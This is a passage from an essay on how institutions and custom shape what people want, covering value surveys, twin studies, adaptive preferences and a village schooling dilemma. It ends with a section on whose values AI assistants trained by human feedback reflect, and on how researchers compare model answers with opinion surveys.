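Institutions can also create differences within a country. In 95 per cent of the countries that Falk and colleagues surveyed, women were less willing to take risks than men. Biology may explain this, but so might a custom, common to nearly all societies, of encouraging boys to take risks and warning girls against them. Under both explanations, the difference counts as variation within countries. Patience is a clearer case, because middle-aged people were the most patient in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, while elsewhere patience declined with age. How patience changes with age therefore seems to depend partly on where people live, but the resulting differences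 between young and old count as variation between individuals.

These surveys also measure desires in the most general terms, much as Stigler and Becker described tastes. Two people may be equally willing to wait a year for money even if one is saving for a daughter's dowry and the other for a chemistry degree. Economists have good reason to omit such details when comparing 76 countries. But Dewey thought custom supplied these details, so a survey that omits them can't test whether he was right.

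### Twin studies of values

Even if much of the variation within countries came from custom, it might come from the customs of particular homes. Twin studies are a way to check. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that differs between people. If both kinds grow up together and identical twins are more alike in their values, genes probably explain the extra resemblance. The simplest version of the method uses the correlation between twins of each kind:

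*heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)*

*shared family environment = correlation for identical twins − heritability*

*individual experience = 1 − correlation for identical twins*

If the correlations are 0.45 and 0.25, then heritability is 40 per cent, the shared family environment accounts for 5 per cent, and the remaining 55 per cent is attributed to individual experience. This last share covers whatever makes twins in the same home differ, including their friends. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology*, a twin study of language problems, explains that this share also includes random variation in biological development and measurement error.

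*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed every published twin study of values. In most of these studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, so no single figure can represent values in general. The shared family environment generally had weaker effects, and individual experience contributed to every value.

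In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath studied 271 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven. They found no effect of the shared family environment, though we might expect the home to matter most while children still live in it. Heritability was 34 per cent for preferring familiar ways over new ones and 49 per cent for caring about other people's welfare over one's own success. Individual experience and error accounted for the rest. With only 271 pairs, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the home, but it should have detected a large one.

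Other twin studies have found similar results. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a paper on people's concern to leave a legacy, reports that the shared family environment has only a modest influence on most adult traits.

The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects their values. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, the formula counts the effect as genetic. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a critique of the method, describes a set of IQ data that also covered adoptees and other relatives. Comparing twins alone gave a heritability of 56 per cent. A fuller model, which allowed for parents passing on their culture and for identical twins having more similar surroundings, reduced this to 33 per cent and attributed 27 per cent to cultural transmission.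 These figures are for intelligence and don't carry over to values, but they show how much the assumption can matter. Parents' choice of partner can bias the result in the opposite direction. People tend to marry partners who share their views, and if those views are partly genetic, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, so the formula will underestimate the influence of genes.

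### How a learned desire can be heritable

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences within one population under its present conditions. Suppose the genetic variance in a value is 4 and the environmental variance is 6, so heritability is 40 per cent. If the government then gives every child the same kind of schooling and this removes 4 units of environmental variance, heritability rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 67 per cent. It rises because schools treat children more alike, while the effect of genes stays the same. A high figure can therefore be a sign that an institution reaches everybody.

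A trait can also be highly heritable even if it could not exist without particular institutions. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, gives a heritability of 51 per cent for media use and 53 per cent for concern about the environment. People don't inherit a wish to watch videos, but genes may affect how easily they get bored, and phones give bored people something to watch. In a village without electricity, people with the same genes might take long walks instead.

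Other people's responses can be part of this process. A baby who cries a lot because of her temperament may be raised differently from her quiet sister, as may have happened with the spoiled children Dewey described. If her parents' response then shapes what she wants, the result counts as genetic in a twin study, because identical twins would provoke similar responses. The difference did begin with her genes, but it affected her desires through what her parents did.

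Customs that every family in a country follows don't count as shared family environment either, since that term covers only differences between families. If every German family celebrates birthdays, birthdays can't make one family's twins differ from another's. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Worldwide Well-Being*. Twin studies find almost no effect of shared environments on happiness, but each study covers only one country and leaves out the differences between nations.

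Suppose the heritability of values within each country is 40 per cent, and a tenth of the world's variation in values lies between countries and comes entirely from their circumstances. Heritability for the whole world is then 40 per cent of the remaining nine tenths, or 36 per cent. Including the differences between countries therefore reduces the genetic influence only slightly. It mainly shows that people do share an environment that matters, that of their country.

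### What the findings rule out

The surveys refute the idea that members of a culture all want the same things, so Wrong was right to warn against an oversocialized picture of people. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, 37 per cent of people in each country are closer to the other country's average than to their own. Learning a stranger's nationality would reduce our typical error in guessing her patience by only about 7 per cent. The pattern also holds outside modern states. When whale hunters, herders and forest gardeners played the ultimatum game, differences between societies accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in offers.

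The shared rankings also make it unlikely that a society could teach its members to want anything at all. None of the dozens of countries studied came close to reversing the usual order. Dewey allowed for biological limits but didn't say how wide they are. For general values like these, they seem fairly narrow.

The twin studies are a problem for explanations that rely on what particular parents teach, such as the idea that East German parents taught their children to rely on the state. They are less of a problem for Tabellini's model, in which parents decide how much effort to spend on teaching honesty. The model concerns changes that nearly all parents in a society make together, and a twin study within that society would not detect them.

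These findings don't measure how much people's desires would change under different institutions. To learn that, researchers have to study cases where institutions did change, as in Germany, or run experiments. The findings also don't show that differences between individuals are independent of society, because the individual experience that accounts for a large part of the variation in values includes teachers, friends and mentors as well as luck.

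### Swidler's tool kit

The sociologist Ann Swidler had a different reason to doubt that cultures differ mainly in what people want. In *Culture in Action* (1986), she argued that culture supplies ways of acting more than ultimate ends. She compared a culture to a tool kit of habits, skills and styles from which people put together ways of living. If she is right, it is not surprising that people in 60 countries rank values alike.

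Swidler's example was young people in poor American neighbourhoods. Critics said these young people failed to get ahead because their culture didn't value success, but when researchers asked them, they said they wanted steady jobs, education and stable marriages, like everyone else. They lacked the manner and know-how that middle-class employers expect. Someone who has grown up learning to get by among friends on the street may sensibly keep doing that instead of competing at something he has never learned to do.

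Swidler also cited Max Weber's argument that early Calvinists worked with discipline because they were anxious about salvation. Their descendants lost that anxiety but kept the discipline and used it to make money. She pointed out that if people's ends determined how they act, the discipline should have disappeared along with the end it served. She made an exception for unsettled times, such as revolutions and religious revivals, when people adopt explicit doctrines and try to live by them.

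Swidler's objection is strong against anyone who explains a group's behaviour by saying that its members have different values. It is weaker against Dewey, who denied that ends and means are separate. A young man who wants a good job in general, but has no idea how to get through an interview, is unlikely to form a definite plan to become an accountant. His tool kit has limited his ends-in-view, even if he ranks ten abstract values just as an accountant does. Her argument does show that we can't infer from someone's conduct that he doesn't want what other people want.

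Her account leaves unclear why people with the same tools use them differently. Stephen Vaisey took up this problem in *Motivation and Justification* (2009). Sociologists often find that people in long interviews explain their choices badly and contradict themselves, which suggests that their values have little influence on their actions. Vaisey replied that people can have strong moral reactions without being able to put them into words. He compared an interview to describing a suspect to a police artist, and a survey to picking the suspect out of a line-up, which most people find much easier.

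Vaisey tested this with a national survey of American teenagers. Interviewers asked them whether, if they were unsure what was right, they would do what made them happy, do what would help them get ahead, follow the advice of an adult they respected, or do what God or scripture told them. Their answers helped predict their behavior more than two years later, such as using marijuana, cheating at school and volunteering, even after he controlled for their friends and background.

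So values seem to guide people's conduct, whether or not people can explain them. But the evidence is a correlation. Some unmeasured trait, perhaps a cautious temperament, may have led certain teenagers both to choose the answer about adults and to stay out of trouble. Vaisey's results also concern differences within one country, and they don't show where people's values came from.

### How settled adults' attitudes are

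If values guide conduct, it matters whether adults ever change them. Many people who are surveyed repeatedly change their answers from one year to the next. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have been in a different mood or misread the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Vaisey found a way to separate lasting changes from temporary ones.

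The method requires interviewing each person three times. Suppose one woman says yes to a question in 2006 and no in 2008, while another says no and then yes. If both have settled views and their answers just vary around them, the order of the answers doesn't matter, and the two women are equally likely to say yes in 2010. If people revise their views and keep the new ones, the woman who said yes in 2008 is more likely to say yes in 2010.

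Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions that the same people answered three times between 2006 and 2014 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The results varied, but the answers to most questions fitted settled views better. Most of the change in people's answers did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and opinions on prominent issues.

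Adolescents' values are less settled. *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025) followed young people in mid to late adolescence for three years. The correlation between their early and later positions relative to one another was 0.56 for how much they valued following rules, and only 0.30 for how much they valued choosing their own actions. Careless answers also lower such correlations, so they may have changed less than these figures suggest.

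This broadly fits Dewey's hopes for schools, but it gives less support to his account of how adults revise their values. He thought people reconsider when a habit stops working. Either few of the habits behind these 183 questions stopped working between 2006 and 2014, or most adults carried on as before when they did.

The evidence from Germany partly supports the first possibility. Individual East Germans changed their minds about what the state should provide while the East was still adapting to Western institutions, but after 2002 they stopped, on average, moving closer to Western views. Passing moods can't explain the earlier change, because they would cancel out in a large group's average. Adults may therefore keep their attitudes as long as their institutions stay the same. If so, the stability that Kiley and Vaisey measured depends partly on how little American institutions changed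 in those years.

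## Judging desires that circumstances have formed

People who have long lived under the same institutions are often at ease with them, which suits anyone who benefits from them. If an official asks village women whether they want more than they have, and they say no, the official can report that nothing needs to change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why a society should judge its choices by how well they satisfy people's wants if people tend to want only what they can get.

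Critics who discount a desire because circumstances formed it have to explain why some origins count against a desire and others don't. If Dewey was right about custom, discounting every desire with a social origin would also discredit the desires of the official and of a reformer who wants to see girls in school, leaving nobody in a position to judge.

### When a desire's origin matters

Logicians warn against the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief merely by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of someone who opposes smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The evidence that smoking is harmful would be just as good if the Nazi party had never existed.

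A belief's origin can matter, though, when it is evidence of how reliable the belief is. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that if someone with good eyesight believes there is a cat on the mat because she saw it there in daylight, the belief is very probably true. If she instead consulted a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, we have no reason to think the belief either true or false, since the toy is right half the time. A source counts against a belief only if it is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

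Many theorists treat desires, which can't be true or false, as evidence of what is good for people, and this evidence can be more or less reliable. Suppose schooling would benefit half the girls in a district. If mothers judge well, perhaps 80 per cent of them refuse schooling when it would not help their daughters, and only 20 per cent refuse when it would. A refusal then raises the probability that school would not help from 50 to 80 per cent. If custom leads 80 per cent of mothers to refuse in both cases, a refusal leaves the probability at 50 per cent, so an official can't treat it as evidence that the mother is right or that she is wrong.

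Sources that mislead people more often than not may be more common for desires than for beliefs. If the people who run a society keep the best things for themselves, and everyone else learns to scorn whatever they can't have, most of what everyone else scorns will be worth having.

A desire can also matter for reasons unrelated to evidence. If a woman wants to spend her savings on a pilgrimage, most people would say the decision is hers, even if a new roof would do her more good. Her upbringing may explain the wish, but it doesn't weaken her claim to decide. Her claim is weaker when someone else, such as her daughter, will live with the result.

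### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox sees grapes hanging out of reach, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster used the story to explain what he called *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to limited options. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing when somebody keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. The French poet La Fontaine, whose version Elster quotes, ended by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

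Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately revise their aims, a process he called *character planning*. A runner with a ruined knee may decide to give up marathons and learn to love swimming. Like the fox, she has fitted her wants to what she can do, but she knows it, and she can still think marathons are worth running. Elster thought that the fox's adjustment undermines autonomy and that the runner's does not.

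Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with this judgement but finds Elster's reasons for it unclear. Elster sometimes suggests that the difference is whether the person is conscious of the change. Colburn replies that most preferences form unconsciously, including harmless ones such as the wish to sleep at night. He argues instead that an influence undermines autonomy when it is *covert*, meaning that it could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. In the interval, people want ice cream and suppose they have good reason to. If someone tells them about the frames, they have to find another reason or regard the wish as an unwelcome craving. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once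 he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them. The runner, however, can know why she took up swimming and still enjoy it.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguished the two by their results, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox in the fable presumably still likes ripe grapes in general, so he has no good reason to dislike the ones he can't reach.

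Even unplanned adjustment can be harmless. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A boy who wanted to be an astronaut may drift into carpentry and come to love it, without noticing that the poor odds of becoming an astronaut influenced him. That doesn't seem to make his love of carpentry any worse.

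### Deprived people who report contentment

Someone deprived from birth may never have wanted anything better, unlike the fox in the fable, who wanted the grapes before he found he couldn't reach them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation can take several forms, and that Elster described only one of them, an unconscious response to the pain of a frustrated desire. Economists and philosophers who study poverty also worry about people who report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant.

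The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were generally more deprived than widowers, but nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent and hardly any of the widows did.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum talked with poor women in India. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not be promoted. She did not protest, and Nussbaum thought she did not see her treatment as a wrong. A third woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband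 who beat her. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum writes that Vasanti seems to have thought of abuse as painful and bad, but as part of women's lot. She did not at that time think of it as a violation of her rights.

These cases differ in what, if anything, had adapted. The widows may have misjudged their health because they compared themselves with other widows. By Nussbaum's own description, Vasanti knew the beatings were bad, so she had not come to like them, but it had not occurred to her that she could object.

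### Sensible bargains

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that Nussbaum's examples show women making the best of bad options. A woman's acceptance of her situation shows only that she thought the alternatives were worse. On Baber's reading, one of these women, Vasanti, ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second and life on the street last. She reasonably believed that the first was not available. She left her husband when her own family, contrary to custom, took her back.

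Baber applies the same reasoning to the fox. The fox would jump for the grapes if they came within reach, so he preferred them all along and had only stopped craving them. As an example of a real change of preference, she cites the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and said much later that her values had changed.

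Offering people a better option and seeing whether they take it is a good test, but Baber makes it too easy to pass. She defines a preference as what a rational person would choose with all the relevant information, so anything a woman chooses after learning more counts as what she preferred from the start. The women in Andhra Pradesh may have ranked clean water first for years and thought it hopeless to ask. Or they may have given it little thought until the programme began, in which case it seems more natural to say that their preferences formed then. Women who still prefer subordination after getting access to small loans meant to give them more independence are a harder case. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber satisfactorily explains an important group of them.

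The philosopher Serene Khader also thinks outsiders often misread poor women, but she keeps the idea of adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three mistakes she warns against. Outsiders may assume that what a woman chose from a few bad options is what she would choose from all possible ones. They may overlook a trade-off that someone has forced on her. For example, a woman may risk getting HIV from her husband because she would lose her income and physical safety if she angered him. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

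Khader's definition therefore doesn't require an adaptive preference to be irrational or unconscious. It has three parts:

- the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a life that goes at least minimally well;
- the person formed it under conditions that do not favour flourishing;
- we believe that she might change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Khader also denies that deprived women generally fail to want what is good for them. A woman may eat last at every meal and still fight for her share of an inheritance. Khader thinks people who want to help should look for such resistance and build on it.

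The reviewer objects that when a woman chooses sensibly among bad options, nothing is wrong with her preferences, so there is no reason to call them adaptive. That is a fair complaint about the label, but Khader's definition still raises two useful questions: whether the thing she prefers does serious harm, and whether she would still prefer it in better conditions. People can investigate both without first deciding whether she is autonomous.

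### A mother who does not want schooling for her daughter

Suppose a mother tells a visiting official that she does not want her eleven-year-old daughter to go to secondary school. The school is an hour's walk away, and the mother would have to pay the fees from her own small earnings. Men often contribute less to the household when women begin to earn, and Crooked Timber's *Some Thoughts About Women's Empowerment* (2018) gives school fees as the classic example of a cost that then falls to women.

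At least three women could give this answer. A frightened mother worries about what could happen to the girl on the road. A disappointed mother longed to go to school as a child, was not allowed to, and has since decided that school is useless. A traditional mother has seen plenty of educated girls and still believes, as her own mother did, that a daughter belongs at home. Philosophers have proposed several tests of how much weight such an answer deserves, and the results differ among the three women.

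### What she would want if she knew more

*Informed-desire theory* defines a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. The disappointed mother might well change her mind if she learned what local girls had done with their schooling. The frightened mother would still refuse to send her daughter to school, because she already knows about the road. But she would rather send her by a safe road than keep her at home, so the official has to ask her about options she doesn't have as well as the ones she does.

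The traditional mother would still say no even though she knows the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey objected that informed-desire theorists improve what a person knows but don't examine her character. Before endorsing a desire, he would ask whether we, or an impartial observer, could approve of someone who had it. In his view, the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. He also denied that anyone could have complete information, since circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. Fully informed people would have nothing left to learn, and Dewey thought learning was part of a good life.

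Dewey was right that information alone may not move the traditional mother. But he had to assume that her daughter's prospects should matter more to her than they do in order to say that her sympathies are too narrow. Marcuse had already pointed out that Dewey made assumptions of this kind. An informed-desire theorist can reply that knowledge of other moral codes is information too. Baber takes this view and accepts that some women might know all about other ways of life and still prefer a code that subordinates them.

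*Summary of Nussbaum & Its Tie To Sexual Ethics* (2019), a blog post, sets out Nussbaum's more general argument that theories based on desire either can't deliver justice where preferences have adapted or implicitly rely on an idea of the good that doesn't depend entirely on desire. If a theorist accepts the traditional mother's answer, the girl stays at home, but rejecting it requires some standard other than what the mother wants.

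### Whether she would accept how she came to want it

Another test is to tell each mother how her desire arose and see whether she stands by it. The disappointed mother would find this hard, since she loses her reason for calling school useless if she realises that she says so only because nobody let her go. The frightened mother can agree that her fear comes from stories about the road and still stand by it, because she has checked that the stories are true. The traditional mother can agree that her own mother taught her what daughters should do, and may be grateful for it.

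The main objection is that the same upbringing may have produced both a person's desire and her acceptance of it. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She sometimes strongly wishes not to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If somebody explained her upbringing to her, she would probably approve of it. Yet Friedman thought she might be more autonomous if she followed her reluctance and questioned her wish to be obedient.

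Colburn responds by requiring the person's reflection itself to be free from covert influence. This helps with brainwashing or self-deception, where the influence works only if the person doesn't know about it. It helps less when a whole community openly teaches an unjust custom and gives reasons for it. Colburn claims only that covert influence is enough to make a person's commitments less than fully her own, and leaves open whether a person free of it could still fail to decide for herself.

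### What her daughter will be able to do

Nussbaum judges desires against a list of central human *capabilities*, which are things every person should be able to do or be. The list includes living a life of normal length, playing, and using one's mind with the help of an education. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some things people want as more central than others, and that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

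By this test, the girl should have the chance to go to school whichever of the three mothers she has. The test is based on what will happen to the daughter, whereas the tests of information and acceptance apply only to the mother. Schooling also leaves the daughter free to choose a traditional life later, since a woman who can read can still stay at home.

Critics often object that the list comes from one culture. As with smoking bans, its origin does not show that it is wrong, so a critic has to say which item people could do without, and why. Baber's objection is more practical. She thinks everything on the list is good, but that the list gives little help when people can't have all of it. She asks whether scarce resources should go to keeping people in rich countries alive to 85, which they may consider a normal age to reach, while people in poor countries die much younger. Education and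 health are both on the list, so it gives little help to a mother who must choose between school fees for one child and medicine for another because she can't afford both. Nussbaum offers the list only as a basis for setting a "decent social minimum."

### Trying it and revising

Dewey would treat the claim that school would be bad for the girl as a hypothesis. The family could test it by sending her for a year, living with the results and then reconsidering. Their evidence would include their own regrets, the girl's complaints, and the approval or disapproval of people who watched. Dewey did not take any of this at face value, because some regrets come from old habits and some complaints are unreasonable.

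A trial can also uncover options that nobody had considered. The frightened mother might find that six girls could walk to school together with somebody's aunt, or that no aunt is free to go with them.

The main objection is that the trial changes the people who judge it, as with the boy who joined a gang. The girl will probably come to value whichever life she is given, like the people raised under institutions M and C, and she can't live both lives to compare them. Some results, such as an assault on the road, are also irreversible.

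Dewey's best reply is that leaving school to marry is harder to revise than staying in school. A girl who has been to school can still marry young and run a household, but one who leaves at eleven and marries at fifteen will find it much harder to go back. So someone who isn't sure what is best for her has a reason to try school first, if the road to school is safe. But this reason appeals only to people who want her to be able to change course later, and the traditional mother may not.

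The table shows how each test treats the three women.

| Test | Frightened mother | Disappointed mother | Traditional mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | No, until the road is safe | Probably yes | Still no |
| Accepting how the desire formed | Her no stands | Her no loses its basis | Her no stands |
| Basic capabilities | The girl needs the chance of schooling | The girl needs the chance of schooling | The girl needs the chance of schooling |
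| Trying it and revising | Find a safe way, then try | Try it | Try it, though she may judge the results by the custom |

The tests give roughly the same result for the disappointed mother, and none gives a reason against making the road safe for the frightened mother. Their results conflict seriously for the traditional mother. How much the philosophical dispute matters in practice therefore depends on how many of the women who say no are like her, which is a question for research.

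### Whether people can criticise the culture that formed them

A *relativist* holds that practices are right or wrong only by the standards of some culture. On this view, the traditional mother's decision is right by her community's standards, and an outsider who objects is just applying his own. People inside the culture would also seem unable to criticise it, since their standards come from it.

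This picture assumes that a culture has a single set of standards, but in surveys most variation in values lies within countries. People can use one part of their culture to challenge another. In *Q and A with Naila Kabeer on Renegotiating Patriarchy*, Kabeer (2024) describes a large change of this kind in Bangladesh, where the preference for sons has declined significantly and many parents are now satisfied with having only daughters. In India, by contrast, parents who wanted fewer children were using selective abortion to make sure they had sons. Kabeer, an economist who has studied Bangladeshi women's lives, believes that ordinary people's ideas and values were the main force behind the change in Bangladesh. In an account published by Oxfam, she reports that women told her they followed both legal and spiritual Islam. They reinterpreted the rules to persuade the family members with authority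 over them to let them earn money and speak up, and they went to great lengths to educate their daughters.

These women found grounds for criticism within their own religion and families, which shows that people can question the customs they grew up with. We can't tell from their accounts how much difference jobs or government programmes would have made by themselves.

Contact with other ways of living can also lead people to question a custom. Baber cites surveys that asked whether a husband may beat his wife in certain situations. In Nigeria, 44 per cent of women said yes in 2003 and 21 per cent in 2013. In Benin, the figure fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Such large falls in about ten years can hardly come only from younger women replacing older ones, so many women must have changed either their minds or how they understood the question. Across countries, women with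 secondary education or more household wealth were the most consistently opposed to beating. But in many countries, women who worked for pay accepted it at least as often as other women.

Baber suspects that many women who said yes were reporting the local rule. Someone who has never heard of another rule may not distinguish between what her community permits and what is right. Through education and wealth she learns that people elsewhere live differently, and she can then ask whether her own community's rule is a good one. This is plausible, but the surveys did not test it, and educated women may just have learned which answer interviewers approve of.

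People harmed by a custom can give others a reason to reconsider it. Dewey thought that moral insight comes from the demands other people make on us, not from solitary reflection. If a girl kept home by custom cries every morning as her friends leave for school, her mother has to respond somehow. She may say that the girl will get over it, but that prediction can turn out to be false.

A relativist can accept all this and say that it explains how standards change without showing that any of them improve. But reformers can make progress without refuting him, by appealing to things their opponents already care about, such as a girl's health or her safety if she is widowed. Surveys suggest that people almost everywhere highly value the welfare of those close to them. This method fails when the people a custom harms can't speak or nobody listens to them. Relativism doesn't help them, and it doesn't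 protect weak societies from strong ones either. If a powerful society's standards require it to convert its neighbours, a relativist has to say that doing so is right by those standards.

### Who should do the judging

*Paternalism* means overriding a person's choice for her own good. Sending the girl to school against her mother's wishes is not quite paternalism, because it overrides the mother's choice for the girl's benefit. But it does assume that the official knows better than the mother what is good for her child.

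Khader tries to avoid paternalism through *deliberative perfectionism*. Outsiders start with a vague and minimal idea of a flourishing life, then work out with the people concerned what it means in their situation and how to achieve it. If the women help to choose the aims and the means, it is harder to accuse outsiders of coercing them or imposing a foreign culture. Khader admits that people who really do not want to flourish remain a difficult case. The reviewer suggests asking whether their preferences harm others by helping to keep an oppressive system going. The traditional mother's preference might do this, since every girl who stays at home makes it a little harder for the next mother to send hers.

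Dewey distrusted the judgment of powerful people even when they meant well. He thought that a person in authority easily comes to suppose that whatever he wants is right, and is "likely to be isolated from the real needs of others." The official in the example has probably never walked the road to the school. He may know more than the mothers about what graduates earn, but he needs them to tell him why they say no. Discussion within the village has its own problems, because husbands and elders may speak first and the women may then agree with them. So it matters whether anyone asks the women privately, and whether anyone asks the girls.

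Before a government decides whose values are better, it can make the road safe, pay the fees and ask the mothers again. Any mother who then says yes did not need her values corrected. Giving a mother money might not be enough, since she also has a household to run. Crooked Timber warns that projects that only raise women's incomes often exhaust the women, because nobody takes over their work at home.

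Adding options is less intrusive than giving orders, but it is not neutral. Once most girls go to school, employers and perhaps suitors will expect schooling, and a girl who stays at home will be worse off than before. The traditional mother could reasonably complain that the government has made her way of life harder without forbidding it.

If she still says no, the main argument for overruling her concerns the daughter, who is too young to have a settled view and whose later desires will depend on the decision. Somebody will shape those desires whether the girl goes to school or stays at home. The case for school is stronger if it leaves her more able to question what it has taught her. But the studies of teachers who reward obedience and of textbooks written to change pupils' politics suggest that not every school does that.

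## AI systems: whose values they reflect and how they affect what people want

A company that trains an AI assistant has to decide which values the assistant will convey, much as a government that opens a school has to decide which values its teachers will pass on. The same assistant may advise a traditional mother in one country and a chemistry student in another, so someone has to choose whose standards its advice follows and whether it may change what either of them wants.

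An assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a program that engineers first train to predict how a piece of text continues. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. From these choices they fit a formula that gives every answer a score, and they adjust the model until its answers score highly. Engineers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The scores usually follow this rule:

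*chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

Suppose a man asks an AI model whether to give up a job abroad to look after his elderly father. Answer A tells him to keep the job and pay for a carer, answer B tells him to go home, and 60 per cent of raters pick A. A's score is then about 0.4 higher than B's. The difference would be the same whether the raters came from two groups with opposite customs or were all undecided and leaned slightly towards A. If engineers trained the model only to score highly, it would give everyone answer A. They usually limit how much this training can change the model, so it may still sometimes give answer B, but the scores don't record who preferred B or why. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, complain that this training method largely treats disagreement as noise to average away.

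### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Researchers can compare a model with a population by asking both the same survey questions. They record how often the model chooses each option, then measure how far its answers are from people's. One common measure is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the population's. The table shows invented answers to the statement that children should look after their elderly parents.

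| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model X | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model Y | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model's answers would have to move an average of one step, out of a possible three, to match the country's, so both models get a similarity score of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. But model X leans the opposite way from the country, while model Y always gives the country's most popular answer. Most variation in values lies within countries, so a model like Y would misrepresent many of the people it seems to match.

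In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues used this kind of measure to compare several models with American opinion polls. The models' answers differed widely from those of most American groups, even when the researchers prompted a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Durmus then led a comparison across countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers closer to that country's, though sometimes the new answers reflected stereotypes. Translating the question did not reliably have the same effect. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the studies are now useful mainly for their method.

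Such scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the prompt. People's answers also change with the wording. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when researchers tell them how many patients survive instead of how many die. So a model whose answers change with the prompt may still have a default leaning, but a researcher who has tried only one prompt can't say how strong it is.

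A man who asks an assistant about his elderly father wants to know what to do. Few people ask an assistant to rate a statement from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A researcher could change only the country in the man's question and compare the advice, which would be closer to what users actually receive than a questionnaire score.

### What ratings leave out

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They started from four influential papers and selected from 576 others that cited them between 2016 and 2024. In 82 per cent of the papers, researchers used preferences as a stand-in for values. In 79 per cent, they neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and in 91 per cent they did not say whose values they meant.

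Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two people read each paper, and they agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or as principles. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53 per cent of papers did is shaky. The finding that most papers took an individual approach to values is also shaky. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures in their table average 70 per cent. They started from papers about learning from human feedback, so it is not very surprising that the papers citing those relied on preferences.

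The central finding still fits how the training works. The formula treats a rater's choice as a fact about what is better, much as Schumpeter's theory of prices took individual demand as given. The engineers could borrow his defence and say that they only want useful answers. That defence is good when someone needs help with a spreadsheet, since nearly everyone wants the same thing from one, but it is weaker for the man with the elderly father, because the raters' customs determine which answer counts as useful.

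*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains why collecting more ratings would not fix this. A ranking doesn't record where it came from or what justifies it. If a woman ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from the people around her. If one community ranks free speech above limits on harmful speech and another does the reverse, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, even though both have reasons. From rankings alone, even the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it would look arbitrary, just as votes alone could not show whether institution M was better than institution C.

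Economists have tried to correct the record of people's choices by excluding those made while addicted, or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information is enough. Preferences can't settle those questions, as informed-desire theorists found with the traditional mother.

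### Aligning institutions as well

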